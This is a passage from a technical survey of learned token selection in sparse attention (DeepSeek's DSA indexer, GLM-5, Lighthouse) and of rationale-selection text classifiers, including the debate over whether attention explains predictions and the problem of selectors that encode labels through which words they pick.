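The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For example, suppose one head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The target is their average, which is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If the indexer's distribution is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.23.

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that only q contributes to the gradient, because the target does not depend on the indexer's parameters. Training changes each score in proportion to p − q, which in this example is −0.3, +0.3 and 0. Wu and colleagues' exact sum gave the selector a gradient of the same form, with the posterior in place of the attention weights.

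The order of p and q in the formula matters. If the full model splits its attention evenly between two tokens and the indexer gives one of them only 0.01, the divergence is 1.61. If the full model gives a token 0.01 and the indexer gives it half, the divergence is 0.64. The divergence therefore penalizes missing an important token more than including a useless one, which suits a selector that picks 2,048 tokens.

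The warm-up takes 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. In the second stage, DeepSeek turns on selection and trains all the parameters with two separate losses.

| Stage | Tokens | Attention | What trains the indexer | What trains the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 2.1 billion | all earlier tokens | KL loss over all earlier tokens | nothing |
| Sparse training | 943.7 billion | 2,048 selected tokens | KL loss over the selected tokens | language-modelling loss |

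The language-modelling loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token, cannot train the indexer because top-k selection passes no gradient back. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) states this explicitly for its own variant of the method. The KL loss cannot train the main model because DeepSeek detaches the indexer's input, so the training program treats the vectors entering the indexer as fixed numbers and computes no gradient from this loss for the layers that produced them.

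The language-modelling loss still influences the indexer indirectly, because it changes the attention weights and therefore the indexer's target. This works only for tokens on the list. If the list leaves out a useful token, the model never computes an attention weight for it, so neither loss has a term that would raise its score. The score can change only through updates made for other tokens, because the indexer uses the same parameters for all tokens.

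*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a problem that can arise when a model trains from scratch. Poor early selections direct attention to uninformative tokens, which weakens both the model's learning and the signal that trains the selector. In pretraining, a run with a short warm-up on full attention did better on short texts and on retrieval from long ones than a run without it.

### How good a teacher attention is

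The expert for word inflection used the correct word to find the action that led to the lowest loss. Attention weights contain no such information, because the model computes them before it writes the next token and nothing checks them against what the task required. If the full model attends to the wrong tokens, the KL loss trains the indexer to select them.

Even where the full model predicts well, a token's attention weight may not reflect its importance. Each head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, so a token with a large weight and a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output. The selector's training target does not account for value vectors.

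Like an expert policy, the teacher can label any state the model reaches. During sparse training, these states reflect the model's own selections, which should limit the compounding errors that come from training only on the expert's states.

Because the target sums attention weights over the heads, an indexer that ranked tokens exactly as the target does would keep every token to which any single head gives more than 6.25% of its weight. The weights of 128 heads total 128, so fewer than 2,048 tokens can each receive more than 0.0625, and the indexer selects 2,048. It could still drop most of the tokens used by a head that spreads its attention thinly. If a head averages over a whole 128K-token text, the selection covers less than 2% of the tokens that head would use.

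Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Adaptation for Long Reasoning*, tested how reliable attention weights are as a guide. Their method, SeerAttention-R, predates DSA and also trains its selector by self-distillation, with the model as its own teacher. A small gate scores blocks of 64 tokens. Its target for each block is the highest attention weight that any token in the block receives, rescaled so that the targets sum to one across blocks, and the loss is again the KL divergence. The gate is trained on 0.4 billion tokens while the original model stays frozen.

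Before training a gate, they had Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, compute full attention at every step and used the resulting weights to pick the blocks. This saves no computation, but it shows what a gate that imitated attention perfectly would achieve. With 2,000 selected tokens, the model matched its full-attention accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. The trained gates typically needed 4,000 tokens to match full attention on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where answers averaged roughly 11,000 to 18,000 tokens. On these tasks, attention weights were a good enough training target, and the gates' errors in imitating them roughly doubled the number of tokens needed.

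Quest, a hand-designed rule that estimates the highest possible attention score in each block, did not match full attention on AIME 2024 even with 8,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested retrieval from long documents or code generation, both major uses of long inputs.

### Quality against the dense model

DeepSeek compared an experimental version of V3.2, which uses sparse attention, with V3.1-Terminus, which uses full attention, and found no substantial drop in performance on short or long tasks. The two models had similar ratings on ChatbotArena, a site where users compare models' answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. But it had also trained on about 946 billion more tokens, which may have made up for some loss from the selection.

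*GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a comparison with far less extra training. The developers converted a 744-billion-parameter model to DSA with a warm-up of similar size and only 20 billion tokens of sparse training. On four tests with 128K inputs, the DSA model tied on one, scored higher on two (97.0 to 95.5 and 86.0 to 79.7), and scored lower on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document (63.0 to 66.3).

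They also measured what each stage of training contributes by evaluating a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on RULER, a test of retrieval and tracking in long texts.

| GLM-4.7-Flash | RULER, 32K tokens | RULER, 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 92.96 | 79.21 |
| DSA, only the indexer trained | 90.09 | 71.35 |
| DSA, indexer and model trained | 93.45 | 78.86 |

The model lost almost eight points at the longest length when its indexer was trained only to copy full attention. Joint training on 150 billion tokens recovered nearly all of that loss. The results do not show whether this was because the indexer improved or because the main model adapted to short lists.

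*GLM-5* calls DSA "lossless by construction" because any earlier token, however distant, can get onto the list. This claim is too strong, since the list still leaves out most of a long text, and the gap of 0.35 points at 128K is a loss, though a small one.

### Where the time goes now

*GLM-5* reports that attention computation falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long sequences, far less than the number of token pairs does. The saving is smaller because the indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. Its work, like that of full attention, quadruples when the text doubles. Dilbaz and colleagues timed the parts of a DeepSeek-V3.2 layer and found that at 128K tokens the indexer's scan takes two thirds of the time spent on attention.

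Most of this scanning is unnecessary. Bai and colleagues kept the indexer in only a quarter of the layers of a 30-billion-parameter model and had each of the others reuse the list from the nearest earlier layer that made one. On a 200,000-token text, the time to read the input fell from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and the writing speed rose from 58 to 86 tokens a second, with negligible loss of quality. Wang and colleagues instead let each layer make its own selection from a shared, compressed set of keys. Their lists captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the attention weight than reused lists did.

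Other developers adopted the approach quickly. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists top-k selection in recent models from six Chinese developers. DeepSeek has kept it through V4.1, and Zhipu AI has used it since GLM-5 in February 2026. MiniMax selects blocks of tokens, Alibaba's Qwen models select groups of four, and Tencent's Hy4 reuses its selections across layers. Moonshot adopted top-k selection in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

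### The case against learned selectors

In *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention*, Peng, Ghosh and Quesnelle (2026) argue for a selector that gets no gradient. They write that learned selectors are prone to collapsing scores and to selections that do not match the attention they serve, and that they tend to need extra losses that must be tuned. The Lighthouse Attention selector has no parameters of its own, so it needs no such tuning. It averages neighbouring tokens into summaries at several levels of detail, then ranks tokens and summaries by the length of their query and key vectors. Ordinary soft attention then runs on the top-ranked entries. The method uses neither the Gumbel-softmax nor the straight-through estimator. The gradient reaches only the selected vectors, so the model learns to make vectors that are useful when selected.

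Lighthouse is used only in training. Peng and colleagues trained models with 530 million parameters on inputs of 98,304 tokens, using Lighthouse for 10,000 steps and full attention for the last 6,000. The baseline used full attention for all 16,000. They also tried a second ranking method, a sparse form of attention that, unlike the first method, compares queries with keys. In the retrieval test, each model had to find one digit hidden in random characters, and guessing would score 0.10.

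| Training | Entries selected per level | Final training loss | GPU hours | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention throughout | | 0.7237 | 303.2 | 0.72 |
| Lighthouse, ranked by vector length | 1,536 | 0.6946 | 179.6 | 0.65 |
| Lighthouse, ranked by thinned attention | 1,536 | 0.6881 | 197.2 | 0.73 |
| Lighthouse, ranked by vector length | 2,048 | 0.6921 | 180.9 | 0.72 |
| Lighthouse, ranked by thinned attention | 2,048 | 0.6969 | 199.7 | 0.76 |

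Using a crude selector for most of the training evidently did not harm these models, and it saved at least a third of the GPU time. The result gives little evidence about learned selectors, because Peng and colleagues did not train one for comparison. They also scored every model after restoring full attention, so the table measures how well a model recovers from selection rather than how well it works with selection. Lighthouse cannot generate text one token at a time, because it needs all the queries at once. For a model that could run efficiently after training, Peng and colleagues suggest replacing the final full-attention stage with a method such as DSA.

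What the selector measures may affect retrieval scores. Ranking by vector length, which ignores whether a query matches a key, scored lower than thinned attention at both list sizes, by 0.08 and 0.04. Each score is an average of 420 trials, so chance could easily produce the smaller gap but probably not the larger one.

DSA's indexer gets no gradient from the language-modelling loss either, so the two methods disagree only over whether imitating attention is worthwhile. MiniMax's experience supports the concern about selections that do not match the attention, but a short warm-up was enough to help.

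### Can any short list be enough?

Ding's objection would apply even to a perfect selector. It concerns a task in which the input contains a table of N bits and an encoded address. Each bit of the address is 1 if a corresponding block of the input contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The answer is the table entry at that address. The model therefore has to combine information from many parts of the input before it can determine which token it needs.

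A Transformer with two layers of full attention can solve this task perfectly by counting in the first layer and looking up the entry in the second. Ding proves that a model with a fixed number of layers and short lists does hardly better than a coin toss on random inputs, whatever functions it uses to score tokens and update its vectors. This holds even when the lists are long enough for information from every token to reach the output.

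Whether a list is too short depends on the number of layers, L. Ding also shows that a sparse model can solve the task exactly if k^(L−1) exceeds N. With lists of 2,048, three layers are enough for a table of four million bits, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has 61 layers. The theorem therefore does not rule out this task for current models at current lengths. However, a real model also needs its layers for other work, and training is not guaranteed to find the solution.

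Ding goes further and suggests that sparse attention may help explain why open models have fallen further behind closed ones, with the lag growing from about three months in October 2025 to about six in late 2026. The evidence is that the lag grew as open developers adopted top-k selection. Ding accepts that differences in computing power and training data also contribute. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* described the gap as already widening in December 2025, when most open models still used full attention, and listed reliance on full attention among the causes.

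### When only one unit is selected

DSA's list of 2,048 tokens leaves much of the selection to soft weighting. *DeepThink* (Chen, 2026) considers the opposite extreme. It proposes, without experiments, a language model that keeps a bank of parameter modules and selects some of them at each step. Selecting modules poses the same training problem as selecting tokens.

Suppose that, unlike in DSA, the selector's scores also set the weights of the selected units. If the scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, selecting the top two and applying softmax gives weights of 0.78 and 0.22. The derivative of the second weight with respect to its score is 0.17, so training can adjust the scores of the selected units. If the selector picks only the top unit, softmax over that single score gives a weight of 1, whatever the score. The derivative is then zero, so ordinary training cannot adjust even the selected unit's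 score.

Chen therefore proposes teaching the route by imitation. The bank starts as an existing model cut into its layers, and the correct choice at each step is the layer that came next in the original. The selector learns by classification, as word-inflection models do from an expert's labels. The loss uses a softmax over all the available units instead of only the selected one, so the correct unit's score gets a gradient even if the selector did not pick it.

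This expert is only a script that runs the layers in their original order, so a selector that copied it perfectly would reproduce the original model. Finding a better route requires further training on the task itself, where the gradient is again zero unless the designer selects more units or uses an approximate gradient.

### What the list of 2,048 tokens shows

DSA's list guarantees that no vector outside it entered the attention for a given token and layer. A map of soft attention weights cannot rule out any token, because every token has a weight above zero.

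The guarantee covers only a single layer, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 makes a separate list in each of its 61 layers, so the lists used to produce one output token total 124,928 entries, nearly the number of tokens in a full 128K text. Many entries are repeats. Dilbaz and colleagues measured the overlap between neighbouring layers as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and found about 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 for GLM-5. Two neighbouring lists share about 1,200 of their 2,048 tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 850 in GLM-5. Even with the higher overlap, 61 lists could contain some 50,000 different tokens.

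A token that is missing from a list can also influence the output through a token on the list, because each listed token's vector carries information from the tokens selected for it in earlier layers. Ding points out that two layers with lists of 2,048 can in principle reach more than four million tokens, so tracing the lists backwards soon leads to the whole text.

Being on the list is weak evidence that a token mattered. The list has a fixed length, so a layer that needs three tokens still selects 2,048, and a text shorter than that is selected whole. The soft weights, which differ from head to head, separate the important tokens from the rest. When Bai and colleagues removed half of GLM-5's indexers, the affected layers used lists made for other layers, and the model's scores stayed comparable. Since neighbouring lists in GLM-5 share fewer than half their tokens, many entries on any one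 list are probably dispensable.

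## Text classifiers that must select their evidence: does selection explain a prediction?

Soft attention weights look like an explanation of a prediction because they mark some words as more important than others, but in 2019 two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether they are one. Hard attention is a stricter alternative for classifying text. One network selects a few words, called a rationale, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone.

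### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested a common type of classifier. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and turns each word into a vector, soft attention takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer computes the prediction. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, words with high weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

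Their other measures were the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the change in the output when they removed the word. On film reviews from the website IMDb, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The correlation between attention and removal was about 0.3. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65. The recurrent network is therefore the likely cause of the mismatch. Each vector it produces can carry information from the whole text, as in the translation system of Bahdanau and colleagues, so the weight on a word's vector is not a weight on that word alone.

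To test the other expectation, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found very different ones. In a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights emphasised "waste", and the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same probability.

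Different attention weights can produce the same score. Suppose a text has three words, and the final layer would give their vectors scores of −4, −2 and 0 if it received each one alone. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an average score of −2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although the second set gives no weight to the word with the most weight in the first.

One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention weights on positive cases changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found, and that a prediction can have more than one good explanation.

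### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search treated the weights as free numbers. In a real network, a layer computes the weights from the text and is trained together with the rest of the network. The search bypassed this layer and chose new weights for each text separately. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and a two-class classifier reduces them to one number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

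They therefore trained complete networks as adversaries, with a loss that rewarded matching the original network's predictions while using different weights. On all four datasets they tried, they found adversaries that were about as accurate as the original network and whose predictions differed from the original's by less than 0.04 on average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights, which cannot exceed 0.69, was between 0.41 and 0.51. So Jain and Wallace were right that such weights exist, but they overestimated how far the weights can move because they searched for them separately for each text.

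Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the original weights contain useful information. They forced a simple model that processes each word without its context to use weights from elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores for identifying diabetes and telling two types of anaemia apart in discharge summaries, and for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, using either single sentences or full reviews.

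| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, original network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
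| Word-by-word model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-by-word model did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights pick out useful words. The adversary's weights mostly gave the word-by-word model little help. But on full reviews the adversary scored 0.905, matching the original network, while the word-by-word model's score fell to 0.700 when it used the adversary's weights. The adversary evidently did not need informative weights to predict well. The test therefore supports the view that ordinary weights are informative about the data, but it does not show that the network's prediction depended on them.

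Wiegreffe and Pinter also dropped two news datasets where equal attention weights worked almost as well as learned ones, since attention can't explain a prediction if the model doesn't need it.

Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that identifies what the model used, and they argue that two incompatible sets of weights cannot both be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that under some definitions an explanation only has to be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people. A second explanation then does not refute the first, and the right test is to ask people. Wiegreffe and Pinter do agree that the adversaries should worry anyone who hopes to find the one true explanation of a prediction in the weights.

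Later work did not settle the question. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a large divergence may indicate an alternative explanation rather than an adversarial one, and that telling which requires knowing the plausible explanations for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversaries trained on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another did not end up with different weights. Two-class tasks may have made attention look easier to manipulate than it is on other tasks.

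### One network selects, another predicts

Jain and Wallace suggested hard attention as a solution and cited *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). In that paper's system, the selector reads the whole text, gives each word a probability of selection, and then draws a 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) for each word. The predictor, a separate network with its own parameters, receives only the words marked 1. It builds its own vectors from those words, so the restriction is stronger than in the captioning and translation models, where a selected vector could carry information from the rest of the input.

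Nobody marks the right words in the training data, which contain only texts and labels. Lei and colleagues instead describe what a good rationale looks like and put that into the cost of a selection z:

cost(z) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if word t is selected and 0 if it is dropped. The sum after λ₁ counts the selected words, so it keeps the rationale short. The sum after λ₂ counts the switches between selected and dropped words, so it favours phrases over scattered words. The experiments used λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ twice as large. With λ₁ at 0.0003, a single ten-word phrase in the middle of a text adds a penalty of 0.0042, made up of 0.0030 for length and 0.0012 for its two switches. Ten isolated words add 0.0150, which is more than the entire mean squared error (0.0087) of a network that read whole reviews.

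A review of 145 words, the average length in Lei and colleagues' data, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, or about 4 × 10⁴³. That is too many to evaluate one by one, so they train the selector with REINFORCE, as in the captioning system, to make selections with a low loss more likely. The update rule they derive has no baseline, and they mention methods for reducing its noise as a possible improvement.

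### Beer reviews

Their main test used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose members rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. A rationale for the smell rating should come from the sentences about smell. In 994 reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence covers, so the researchers could measure precision, the share of selected words that are in sentences about the aspect being rated.

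| Percentage of selected words in the right sentences | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Soft attention, words with the highest weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All three methods selected 13 or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. The selector was better than soft attention by 15 to 16 points on appearance and palate and by about 7 points on smell.

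Two features of the test make the result look better than it otherwise might. First, a word counts as correct if it is anywhere in the right sentence, even if it has no bearing on the rating. Second, Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual. In the full data, the correlation between two aspects averages 63.5%, because people who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste. Lei and colleagues warn that this can confuse a model.

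They also tested the method on finding similar questions in a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Using about 12% of the words in the question's body, the system scored 54.6 on a standard retrieval measure, compared with 53.0 using the whole body. Using the question titles, which people write as summaries, it scored 60.0.

### Replacing REINFORCE with a relaxation

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, kept the two networks but changed the training method. Each word's vector is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution they call HardKuma. To produce a gate, the method draws a number from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, stretches the range to −0.1 through 1.1, and then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

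For each word, the selector computes two parameters that set the shape of the smooth distribution. When both are 0.5, a gate is exactly 0 in 16% of draws, exactly 1 in 21%, and in between in the remaining 64%. A draw of 0.01 from the smooth distribution stretches to −0.09 and becomes 0, while a draw of 0.56 becomes a gate of 0.57. As with the Gumbel-softmax, the randomness comes from outside the network, so backpropagation can pass through the gates that fall between 0 and 1.

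The probability that a gate is exactly 0 has a simple formula, so the program can compute the expected length of the rationale and its gradient without sampling. Bastings and colleagues use this to set a target length, such as 7% of the words. During training, the penalty on length rises while the model selects more than the target and falls while it selects less. Lei and colleagues had to find suitable values for λ₁ and λ₂ by trial.

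With the same share of words selected, the relaxed model's precision on the beer reviews was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, against 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for the paper's own version of the REINFORCE model. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, the relaxed model was 45.8% accurate using about 40% of the text, against 42.2% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for a network that read all the text.

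The selection is only partly hard, however. After training, each gate takes its most likely value. Words with a gate of 0 are excluded, but words with a gate between 0 and 1 reach the predictor at partial strength.

### Teaching the selector from a trained classifier

By 2020 the two sides of the attention dispute were working together. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, whose other authors were Pinter and Wallace, avoid passing any gradient or reward through the selection. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

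- Train an ordinary classifier on whole texts, and compute an importance score for each word from its attention weights or gradients.
- Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, of each text.
- Train a new classifier on these snippets only.

The importance scores do not have to be faithful. If the ordinary classifier's attention weights are misleading, the snippets may be poor, but the new classifier still receives no other text. DeepSeek's indexer also learns from attention, but it selects input for the same model whose attention it copies.

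Jain and colleagues compared the three training methods using BERT, a Transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, instead of the original recurrent networks. The table gives the better F1 score in each case from selecting either separate words or continuous passages.

| | Review sentences | News topics | Medical abstracts | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text selected | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
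| Whole text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| REINFORCE (Lei and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Relaxation (Bastings and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | | 0.44 |
| Importance scores (FRESH) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

FRESH performed nearly as well as a classifier that reads the whole text on several tasks. It had an advantage in this table because it could also choose between attention and gradients. When limited to attention and separate words, it still led clearly on three tasks but fell a point behind REINFORCE on news topics and reading comprehension.

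The REINFORCE model's main weakness was again unreliability. On review sentences, its runs scored from 0.47 to 0.84, while runs of FRESH with attention scored from 0.80 to 0.82. The REINFORCE model also needed an extensive search for good settings. Both older methods tended to select either the whole text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues had to make them select a fixed length of text.

The poor scores of the relaxation contradict the results of Bastings and colleagues, where it beat REINFORCE. Jain and colleagues suggest that setting word vectors to zero may harm a Transformer, especially if its lower layers stay fixed, as they did here. They also did no search for settings for this model. (The 0.77 on news topics can't be the mean of five runs, as the paper describes it, because the runs ranged from 0.18 to 0.78.)

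### What "faithful by construction" covers

A reader of a rationale may want to know which words the predictor used, why the selector chose them, and whether a person would have given the same reasons. The design of these models answers only the first question, by guaranteeing that unselected words contributed nothing to the prediction. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics*, a 2021 paper discussed below, calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion".

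The guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole model, because the selector reads the entire text. Changing an unselected word can change the selection and, through it, the prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily show why it selected a particular rationale.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a "dominant selector", which implicitly makes the decision and then steers the predictor towards it. In one example, a review calls a book holder nice and sturdy but too expensive for a piece of plastic. If a selector highlighted only the praise, the predictor would correctly report a positive review. But the selector would already have weighed the praise against the price, and the rationale would not show this.

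### Answers hidden in the selection

The selected words may contain no evidence for the prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) gives an example with two classes. The selector classifies the whole text, then selects the first word if the class is negative and the last word if it is positive. The predictor only has to learn which position means which class. This one-word rationale is compact and sufficient for a correct prediction, but it doesn't explain what in the text determined the class.

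A length penalty does not stop the selector from signalling the label through its choice of words. A selector that picks one word from a 145-word review has 145 possible signals, and a label with two values needs only two. The selector can also create a correlation that was not in the data. For example, first words have no particular connection with negative reviews until the selector starts picking them for those reviews. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) traces the problem to misleading correlations of this kind, which arise even in clean datasets.

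Yu and colleagues looked for such codes in the model of Lei and colleagues, using only the sentences about a beer's appearance. The selector tended to pick colour words. It selected "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Since most reviews of appearance start with the colour, they suspect that the selector used some colours to stand for positive reviews and others for negative ones. The evidence is indirect, because colours could also carry some real information about ratings. The model was right 76.4% of the time, against 82.3% for a network that read everything.

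Their stronger evidence comes from a selector that first predicts the label from the whole text, then uses that label as an extra input when choosing words. This makes a code easier to learn. To detect such a code, they measured how well a separate network could predict the label from the unselected words. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, with about eight words selected.

| Selector | From the selected words | From the remaining words |
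|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei and colleagues, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

A network that read the whole text reached 87.1% accuracy. The selector that predicts the label first nearly matched this with eight words, but removing those words did less damage than removing random ones. The useful evidence was still in the remaining text, so the eight words must have carried the label mainly as a code. On reviews that covered all aspects, the same selector had the highest accuracy of the models compared, 87.1%, but only 68.4% of its words came from the right sentences, compared with 86.1% for the model of Lei and colleagues.

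Their remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when this network fails. If the selector uses a code, the real evidence stays outside the rationale, where the complement predictor can find it, so the selector does better by selecting the evidence. In the test on all aspects, this raised precision from 68.4% to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point. But the selector may still make the decision by itself, because the complement predictor only ensures that the rationale contains evidence for that decision.

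Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) address this problem by changing the predictor. *Have We Learned to Explain?* shows that training the selector and the predictor together allows the selection to encode the prediction. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a predictor trained to estimate the label from any subset of the input, so it has not learned the selector's private code. Given the first word of a review, it would estimate the label from the word's meaning, which is usually weak evidence, and the encoded answer would be lost. Their training method, REAL-X, uses the same kind of predictor to train the selector.

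Codes like the one in the example of the first and last words occur in practice. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its networks developed codes in most cases. By the end of training, a text's class determined whether the selector picked the opening sentence or a later one. The paper's remedy was to discard versions of the model in which the positions of the selected sentences differed too much between the classes. That check can catch codes based on position but would miss one based on colours.

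FRESH does not reward its selector for helping the final classifier, so the selector has no incentive to encode the label in its selections. The final classifier could still learn an accidental pattern if the first classifier's attention tends to fall on different positions for different classes.

### Two networks that lock each other in

Even without a code, the selector and predictor can settle on poor evidence. Yu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* with a two-sentence text whose first sentence is more informative. The table gives the loss for each combination of selector and predictor.

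| | Predictor adapted to sentence 1 | Predictor adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1. But suppose training starts with the selector picking sentence 2 and the predictor adapted to it, which gives a loss of 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the selector changes, because the predictor has never learned to use sentence 1, and to 20 if only the predictor changes. Neither network can lower the loss by changing alone, so both stay as they are.

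Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. If it picks sentence 1 with probability π, the average loss is 20 − 19π with a predictor adapted to sentence 1 and 2 + 8π with one adapted to sentence 2. The lower of the two losses is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and then falls to 1 at π = 1. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is always concave in π when the predictor adapts fully. This is because the average loss for any fixed predictor is a straight line in π, and the lowest of several straight lines can bend only downwards.

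Soft attention has a more favourable loss surface under certain assumptions, because the predictor receives some of both sentences and keeps learning about both. However, its best solution may put more weight on the worse sentence, so its weights can be misleading. A2R, the proposed remedy, uses both kinds of attention. One predictor receives the selected words, and another receives an average of the words weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns from the second predictor's loss, plus a penalty when the two predictors' outputs differ. After training, A2R keeps only the first predictor.

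Yu and colleagues deliberately caused the problem in beer reviews, where the first sentence is usually about appearance and almost never about aroma or palate. In one test, they trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 20 passes through the data before the selector joined the training. In another, they started each review with a comma or a period, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. "Agreement" in the table is the F1 score of the selected words against the sentences that people had marked.

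| Test | Method | Accuracy | Agreement | First sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, predictor trained on first sentences | Two networks | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5% |
| | A2R | 80.0 | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate, predictor trained on first sentences | Two networks | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% |
| | A2R | 76.7 | 0.6 | 97.0% |
| Aroma, punctuation mark | Two networks | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9% |
| | A2R | 85.8 | 53.2 | 29.8% |
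| Palate, punctuation mark | Two networks | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0% |
| | A2R | 83.6 | 43.5 | 29.6% |

The remedy helped in three of the four tests but failed when the palate predictor had trained on first sentences. A version that learned from soft attention alone also failed in that test, so the favourable shape of the soft loss was not enough. Yu and colleagues suspect that the overtrained predictor no longer passed on a useful gradient.

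With the punctuation mark, the ordinary model for aroma was only 2.5 points less accurate than A2R, although it almost always selected the wrong sentence as its rationale. A developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect this problem.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree without interference, because a beer's ratings for different aspects are correlated. When the ordinary model trained on aroma or palate, it selected sentences about the overall impression for more than 20% of the reviews during the first seven passes. A stronger encoder seems to make this worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that, with BERT, misleading correlations between aspects have significantly more influence and the selections degenerate more severely than with a recurrent network.

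### Do the rationales match human reasons?

On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised agreement with the human markings from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma. Adding a complement predictor to the ordinary model did not help on palate (50.3), so a method that prevents codes does not necessarily prevent interlocking. On film reviews, where people had marked short phrases, A2R scored 34.9 and the ordinary model 24.1, so even A2R's selections differed widely from the words people marked.

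Agreement also depends heavily on the test. In the same comparison, the relaxation of Bastings and colleagues had a precision of 45.4% on palate, about half the 89.8% in their own experiment. In their experiment, the model predicted a rating and had a target of selecting 7% of the words. In the later comparison, it predicted one of two classes and usually selected one or two long passages.

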